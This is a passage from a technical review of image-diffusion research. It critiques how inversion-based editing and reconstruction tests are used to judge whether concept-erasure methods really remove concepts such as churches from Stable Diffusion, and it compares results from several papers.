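The Spiderman experiment has the same problem. Li and colleagues drew the original noise without using a prompt, but recovering it from the picture requires the prompt that generated the picture. Exact inversion under the empty prompt would generally produce different noise. The experiment shows that an inaccurate code can spoil an edit, and Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues likewise found that more accurate inversion made edits preserve more of the original, but neither result shows that the source prompt causes poor edits.

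The one-dimensional example predicts that some source prompts will hinder an edit. Suppose the edit should turn x = 2, a typical image for A, into an image for B. Regenerating under B succeeds if the code was found under A or the empty prompt, but returns the original image if the code was found under B. Similarly, someone who inverts the cat photograph under "a tiger sitting next to a mirror" and regenerates with the same prompt at w = 1 gets the cat back. The edit fails because the reconstruction is perfect, even if the model is very good at drawing tigers. Stronger guidance during regeneration would push the picture towards a tiger, but the source prompt would still have made the edit harder.

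Ju and colleagues tested part of this prediction on PIE-Bench by varying the guidance scale used for inversion. They used Direct Inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt and kept the guidance scale for regeneration at 7.5.

| Inversion scale | Background PSNR (dB) | CLIP score, whole picture | CLIP score, edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.86 | 25.04 | 22.08 |
| 1 | 27.22 | 25.02 | 22.10 |
| 2.5 | 27.35 | 25.09 | 22.15 |
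| 5 | 25.88 | 24.02 | 21.17 |
| 7.5 | 22.76 | 21.66 | 19.42 |

Edits were practically the same whether the inversion used the caption (guidance scale w = 1) or the empty prompt (w = 0). If traces of the caption in the code seriously hindered editing at w = 1, removing the caption should have improved the CLIP scores, but it didn't. The comparison isolates the effect of the code fairly well, because the source run still used the caption after the inversion and Prompt-to-Prompt therefore had its usual attention maps to copy.

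In the last two rows, edits followed the target prompt less well when the source prompt had a stronger influence on the inversion. This may support Li and colleagues, but plain DDIM inversion also makes much larger step errors at those scales, and these alone could harm the edit. Repeating the test with an exact solver would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Editing without a noise code

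SDEdit adds random noise to the photograph, stopping at an intermediate level where some of the picture is still visible, and then removes the noise under the target prompt. It needs no noise code or source prompt. In the ImageNet test it succeeded much less often than null-text inversion, but it shows that the target word can replace an object without inversion. Hertz and colleagues also obtained good edits of a cat photograph from random noise, using the model's attention maps to restore everything outside the edited region.

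*FlowEdit* (2024) develops inversion-free editing for the velocity-based models FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. At each step it mixes random noise into the photograph to obtain a noisy source latent. It then adds the changes made so far to obtain a noisy target latent, and updates the edited picture by

change = step size × (velocity at the target latent under the target prompt − velocity at the source latent under the source prompt)

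At the first step the two latents are identical, so any difference between the velocities comes from the prompts and their guidance scales. If these are also the same, the difference is zero at every step. The output is then the unchanged photograph, whether or not the prompt describes it accurately, and this requires no noise code.

In practice, the target prompt gets stronger guidance than the source prompt. For the examples at the start of the paper, *FlowEdit* uses a source scale of 1.5 and a target scale of 3.5 to 5.5 with FLUX, and a source scale of 3.5 and a target scale of 13.5 with Stable Diffusion 3. One of these examples also ends with 15 ordinary sampling steps that use only the target prompt. InfEdit, an earlier inversion-free method, takes a related approach, but Gomez-Trenado and colleagues note that it needs extra cues to preserve structure reasonably well.

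If a method can replace the cat with a tiger without using a noise code, a successful edit doesn't show that the code represents a cat. It is better evidence that the network responds to "tiger" when it receives a noisy picture of a cat. The source word may still matter, because *FlowEdit* subtracts the prediction made under "cat", and Prompt-to-Prompt uses the map for "cat" to place the tiger. But a convincing result doesn't show how much the source word contributed, because the target word might have changed the most prominent animal in the picture under any source prompt.

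### A controlled edit test

A sound test would vary the source prompt, the copied maps and the noise code separately. An experimenter could invert the photograph of the cat by the mirror under four prompts: the correct caption, the empty prompt, a partly wrong caption with "dog" for "cat", and an unrelated caption about surfing. An exact sampler such as EDICT would prevent step error from biasing the comparison between prompts. Every code would then go through the same edits at the same guidance scales.

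The prompts for the inversion and the source run need to be controlled separately. A source run with an empty prompt has no attention map for "cat" to copy, so an edit could fail because of the missing map rather than the latent code. Ju and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the inversion.

| Comparison | What it would show | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, empty, partly wrong and unrelated prompts during inversion | Whether the prompt's influence on the code affects the edit | Ju and colleagues compared the caption with the empty prompt |
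| Edits with and without copied maps | Whether the code and the target word suffice | Hertz and colleagues on generated pictures; Ju and colleagues with EDICT; Gomez-Trenado and colleagues with SAGE |
| Random noise in place of the code, with the same copied maps | Whether the code contributes anything beyond the maps | *FlowEdit* and SDEdit work without a code, but they preserve the picture by other means |
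| Replacing a word for an absent object | Whether the source word must match something in the picture | None of the experiments above |
| Regenerating with the source prompt unchanged | How much the picture changes without any edit | Reconstruction tests, often with different settings |

Mismatched source prompts are the largest gap in the first comparison, because Mokady and colleagues' measurements with random captions concern reconstruction only.

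For the absent object, the source prompt could be "a cat and a bicycle", with "motorbike" replacing "bicycle" in the target prompt. In the earlier attention example, "bicycle" had some weight on the mirror's frame, so copying its attention map might turn part of the mirror into a motorbike. For comparison, "motorbike" could replace "mirror" in the correct caption. If both edits changed the mirror equally, the source word would only have marked a position, and the test would not be evidence that the network had matched the word to the right object.

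The score should apply to each picture separately, so that opposite failures can't cancel out in an average. An edit would count as correct only if judges saw a tiger and no cat in the intended region, and if the rest of the picture changed no more than it did when reconstructed with the source prompt. The judges would need to see the original photograph. A vision-language model could answer the same questions for thousands of edits, provided that its answers agreed with people's on a sample. The unedited photograph should be scored the same way, because a method that can't score higher than it hasn't been shown to edit the image.

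Comparing source words would then be most informative. If changing "cat" to "tiger" succeeds much more often than changing "bicycle" to "tiger" on the same photograph, the model has used the match between "cat" and the animal in the picture. If both succeed equally often, the edit shows only that the model can draw a tiger over whatever stands out most.

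## Reconstruction tests on models with an erased concept

Training a new model without certain pictures is expensive, so concept erasure changes a trained model until a prompt such as "a church" no longer produces a church. The model may have lost the concept, or it may only have stopped connecting it with the word. Several research groups have tried to find out which by inverting pictures of the erased concept. When the pictures came back intact, they concluded that the model still had the concept. This is doubtful, because even a network that has learned nothing can return a picture inverted through it.

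### Inverting churches after erasing "church"

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that after a successful erasure, no probable noise code should produce a good picture of the concept. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The six concepts included churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, the tench (a freshwater fish) and Van Gogh's style, though they did not test every method on every concept. They inverted pictures of each concept with their captions, using a solver that iteratively refines each inversion step, and then regenerated the pictures from the resulting codes.

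The mean PSNR was above 25 dB for every method and concept. It was about 32.5 dB for parachutes, 31.4 for tench, 28.7 for churches and 27.5 for Van Gogh's style. Rusanovsky and colleagues attribute these differences to texture, because bricks and brushstrokes are harder to reproduce than open sky. A classifier recognised the concept in 96% of the church reconstructions and 94% to 98% of the parachutes, but in only 80% to 86% of the garbage trucks and 76% to 78% of the tench.

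In the same test, the unmodified model averaged 28.71 dB for churches, and the seven models with "church" erased averaged between 28.71 and 28.76 dB. Either all seven methods left the concept completely intact or PSNR can't detect that a concept is missing, and the scores fit both explanations equally well.

### How probable the noise codes are

Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the probability of the noise code under the normal distribution from which generation starts. They report it as a negative log-likelihood, so a higher number means a less probable code. For a code z with 16,384 entries it is

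negative log-likelihood = 15,056 + ½ × (sum of the squared entries of z)

This depends only on the code's length. Random draws average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90.

To compare groups of pictures, they use a ratio that they call the relative distance:

relative distance = distance from the erased concept's codes to random noise / distance from ordinary photographs' codes to random noise

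The ordinary photographs come from COCO. Each distance measures how much of one histogram of negative log-likelihoods would have to move, and how far, to match another. A ratio near 1 means that the two sets of codes are about equally far from random noise. A successful erasure should give a high ratio, and the paper's illustrative example has a ratio of 43. The highest ratio Rusanovsky and colleagues found was 2.49 (2.43 in their appendix), for parachutes after erasure with ESD, a method that trains the model to steer away from the concept. They conclude that the erased models can still produce the concepts from reasonably probable codes.

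The idea has some theoretical support, because a mismatched prompt can give an image a code that random sampling would be very unlikely to produce. If the model no longer associates "church" with churches, inverting a picture of a church under that caption should yield an improbable code. The code's probability can therefore reflect the erasure even when PSNR does not. However, the ratio built on this probability has several problems.

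The ratio seems to depend mostly on the kind of picture. It is 2.17 for parachutes, 2.06 for churches and 0.52 for tench in the unmodified model, and 2.43, 2.00 and 0.42 after erasure with ESD. Rusanovsky and colleagues note that many erased models score close to the unmodified one, and take this as a sign that those models still contain the concepts. But they have no score for a model that lacks the concept, so nobody knows whether its ratio would be 43 or also about 2.

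The distance also increases whether a code is too short or too long, even though a code that is too short is more probable than a random draw. For churches in the unmodified model, the two groups of codes are much closer to each other than either is to random noise, so both probably deviate in the same direction. The one church code for which the paper gives a value is too short, as were the average codes in Mokady and colleagues' experiments. If this holds for the whole group, churches have a ratio of 2 because their codes are more probable than those of ordinary photographs, whereas a high ratio is supposed to indicate less probable codes.

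General damage to the model can also lower the ratio, which makes the model seem to have retained the erased concept especially well. For one concept, two erasure methods moved the codes of ordinary photographs more than twelve times as far from random noise as they were in the unmodified model. This increased the denominator, and the ratio fell from 1.37 to 0.54 with one method and 0.80 with the other.

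The limits of 25 dB and 2.49 also do not hold throughout the paper. When Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for several distinct codes for each picture, churches averaged only about 23 dB. The ratio for churches was 2.94 in the unmodified model and 4.47 after ESD. Erasure might have caused this increase, but the ratio fell to 1.23 and 0.96 with two other erasure methods, and the test used only five pictures per concept.

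### The shuffled church

Rusanovsky and colleagues considered whether inversion might be too powerful for this purpose. To check, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result with a model from which "church" had been erased. They then regenerated the picture and put the patches back in order. The classifier's score for "church" had dropped from 0.99 to about 0.0001, although CLIP similarity to the word fell by only 10%.

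| Picture | Negative log-likelihood of the code | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Original church | 23,050 | 26.3 |
| Shuffled church | 23,890 | 15 |

The original's code is about 2 standard deviations shorter than a typical random draw, while the shuffled picture's code is about 7 standard deviations longer, so random sampling would practically never produce it. Code probability can therefore help identify some pictures that don't suit the model. Rusanovsky and colleagues take this as evidence that their analysis is coherent.

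But shuffling does much more than remove the church. It puts a hard edge around every patch, which hardly any photograph has. A picture of a church would still contain walls, windows, sky and trees, which a model never trained on churches would have learned from other pictures. Its code could easily be as ordinary as that of a picture of any other building. The control shows that the measure responds to a picture unlike any photograph, not that it would respond to a picture of an unfamiliar church.

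The low PSNR is even harder to interpret because it also depends on the solver. When Rusanovsky and colleagues raised the number of refinements per step from five to ten, without changing the model, the PSNR of the unshuffled church fell from 26.3 to 16.9 dB, nearly as low as that of the shuffled one.

### An untrained network

A network with random weights is a better control because it can't have retained anything. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that inversion through such a network under the empty prompt can also return a recognisable version of the picture, as the theory predicts.

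They also found a way to detect the problem in this case. As inversion adds noise, the latent's squared length should rise predictably from the picture's value to that of random noise. It roughly did in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it fell in the untrained network. Xiang and colleagues therefore discount reconstructions whose latents become far too short, and report that erased models still return the concept under this stricter condition.

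A collapse of this kind would be easy to miss with the measures in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. A code that is much too short has a very high likelihood. Rusanovsky and colleagues don't use likelihood as an absolute score, because a code of zeros, the most probable one, gave them a poor picture. The relative distance might not reveal the collapse either. An untrained network would probably shorten the codes of both churches and ordinary photographs, so their distances would be similar and the ratio close to 1.

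The stricter condition rules out networks that have learned nothing, but a model trained on millions of photographs, none showing a church, would probably meet it. Such a model is the most important control for erasure, and none of these studies includes one. Training a second Stable Diffusion would be expensive, but a small model trained on 32 × 32 images with one class left out would be affordable, and it would at least show whether a missing class can be detected from the code's length.

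### Changing the caption and the model

Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted each picture only with its own caption. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) come closer to the missing comparison between prompts in *M-ErasureBench*. They used three methods to erase everyday classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then inverted and regenerated pictures of those classes under four prompts: the empty prompt, "image", "object" and the name of the erased class. They used an object detector to check whether the class was visible in the result.

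The erased models produced the erased class in 15% to 27% of pictures when given random noise and an ordinary prompt. After inversion with the empty prompt, they produced it in 93% to 95%. For all three methods, the share was over 70% after inversion with the prompt "image" and over 50% with the name of the class.

Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure disrupts the link between text and image without fully removing the concept. That may be correct, but the results would look much the same if the concept were gone. An empty source prompt cancels guidance, so inversion should return most pictures whatever the model has learned. The other prompts restore guidance, in these experiments at a scale of 7.5, which often ruins reconstructions even in models with nothing erased. The lower rate under the class name could come from guidance, erasure or both. None of the four prompts was a false caption,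 such as "ship" for a picture of a cat.

They also inverted the pictures with the unmodified model and regenerated them with the one whose concept had been erased. This test is more informative because inversion and regeneration no longer follow the same differential equation, so any change that erasure made to the predictions can't simply cancel out.

| Erasure method | Class visible, erased model in both directions | Class visible, inverted with the unmodified model |
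|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| ESD | 92.9% | 57.3% |

All the figures are for the empty prompt. UCE rewrites only the weights that carry text into the cross-attention layers, and swapping the models didn't change its results. ESD evidently changed the predictions even when no text named the class, since more than a third of the pictures lost the class after the swap. This change was nearly invisible when ESD did both the inversion and the reconstruction, so a test that uses the same model in both directions can hide a large effect of erasure. The swap doesn't show that ESD removed the concept, because an arbitrary change to the predictions would also spoil the reconstruction.

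### Relearning a concept

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, measure how much of a concept returns after a model has briefly trained on a few examples. Their recovery score is

(accuracy after relearning − accuracy after erasure) / (accuracy before erasure − accuracy after erasure)

where accuracy is the share of pictures in which a classifier finds the concept. A score of 100% means full recovery. The pictures come from 50 text prompts about the object and start from random noise, so unlike an inverted photograph, the input doesn't already contain a church.

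The table combines their scores for churches with the inversion results of Rusanovsky and colleagues. The two groups may not have used the same copy of each erased model.

| Erasure method | PSNR after inversion (dB) | Relative distance | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.71 | 2.06 | – |
| Forget-Me-Not | 28.75 | 1.96 | 75% |
| SPM | 28.74 | 2.01 | 75% |
| ESD | 28.76 | 2.00 | 72% |
| SalUn | 28.74 | 1.78 | 62% |
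| EraseDiff | 28.73 | 1.89 | 51% |
| AdvUnlearn | 28.71 | 2.02 | 18% |
| Scissorhands | 28.71 | 2.17 | 2% |

The inversion scores hardly differ between methods, but the recovery scores range from 2% to 75%. The same pattern holds for parachutes, where recovery is 81% after ESD and 0% after Scissorhands.

Polowczyk and colleagues call the easily reversed cases short-term forgetting, where the concept remains but the prompt no longer triggers it. In long-term forgetting, they argue, training has replaced the concept itself. They suggest using inversion to distinguish the two, since it should reconstruct a picture accurately after short-term forgetting but alter it after long-term forgetting. In their example, ESD reconstructed its pictures but another method changed them. The church results above don't fit this rule, because Scissorhands reconstructed its pictures as accurately as ESD did.

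The recovery score is also an imperfect measure of retained knowledge. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which the test prompts must pass through. Its score of 18% may mean that the encoder still blocks the words, even if the image network can draw churches as well as before. Scissorhands may have damaged the model more generally. A version that erased a different concept had an FID of 129 on ordinary captions, compared with 17 for the unmodified model. A high score could partly reflect how quickly the model learns something new. Giving the same few examples to a model that had never seen a church would show how much of the score comes from new learning.

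### Tests with and without a search for text

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) compared several kinds of test on the same erased models. The models covered seven erasure methods, ten objects and three artistic styles. Some tests search for a text input that brings the concept back. Others give the erased model part of a picture made by an unmodified model, either a finished picture with its centre masked or one in the early stages of generation. Another adds extra noise while the erased model generates an image from an ordinary prompt.

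The table gives the percentage of results in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The text search is the more successful of the two tried. The unfinished picture comes from the unmodified model after 10 of 50 steps.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Text search | Unfinished picture | Masked picture | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0 | 77.7 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 21.9 |
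| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 30.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 27.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 1.1 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 11.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 2.7 |

STEREO and Task Vector do equally well against the text search, but STEREO fails more often than Task Vector when given an unfinished picture, and Task Vector fails more often when Lu and colleagues add noise. Tests of the same type can also give different results. The first text search recovered RECE's erased objects 58.2% of the time, and the second only 7.2%.

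All seven methods failed almost equally according to the masked-picture scores. But the mask covered only about 19% of the picture and the classifier was applied to the whole picture, so a church with a meaningless patch in the middle could still count as a church. CLIP scores for the masked area alone separate the methods better, falling from 29.5 for the unmodified model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The test with unfinished pictures has a milder form of the same weakness, because the unmodified model has already set some of the layout before the erased model continues. Inversion gives the erased model even more information about the picture, since its code comes from the finished picture.

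The noise test doesn't supply any part of a picture, but Lu and colleagues generated 24 versions for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP scored as the best match to the concept. A model that drew the object in 1% of independent attempts would draw it at least once in 24 attempts about 21% of the time. Some of ESD-u's rise from 1.0% to 27.7% may therefore come from the repeated attempts rather than the noise.

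The text searches give the best evidence that some methods leave a concept in place. They start from random noise, so the model has to draw the object itself, and models edited with UCE and ESD-x did so in about two thirds of cases or more. Both methods change only the cross-attention layers, so the rest of the network can plausibly still draw what it drew before. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that can't draw a church may have lost churches in particular or become worse at drawing in general. Gradient ascent and STEREO resisted the text searches best, but the classifier also recognised unrelated objects in only about 52% of their pictures, compared with 75% for UCE.
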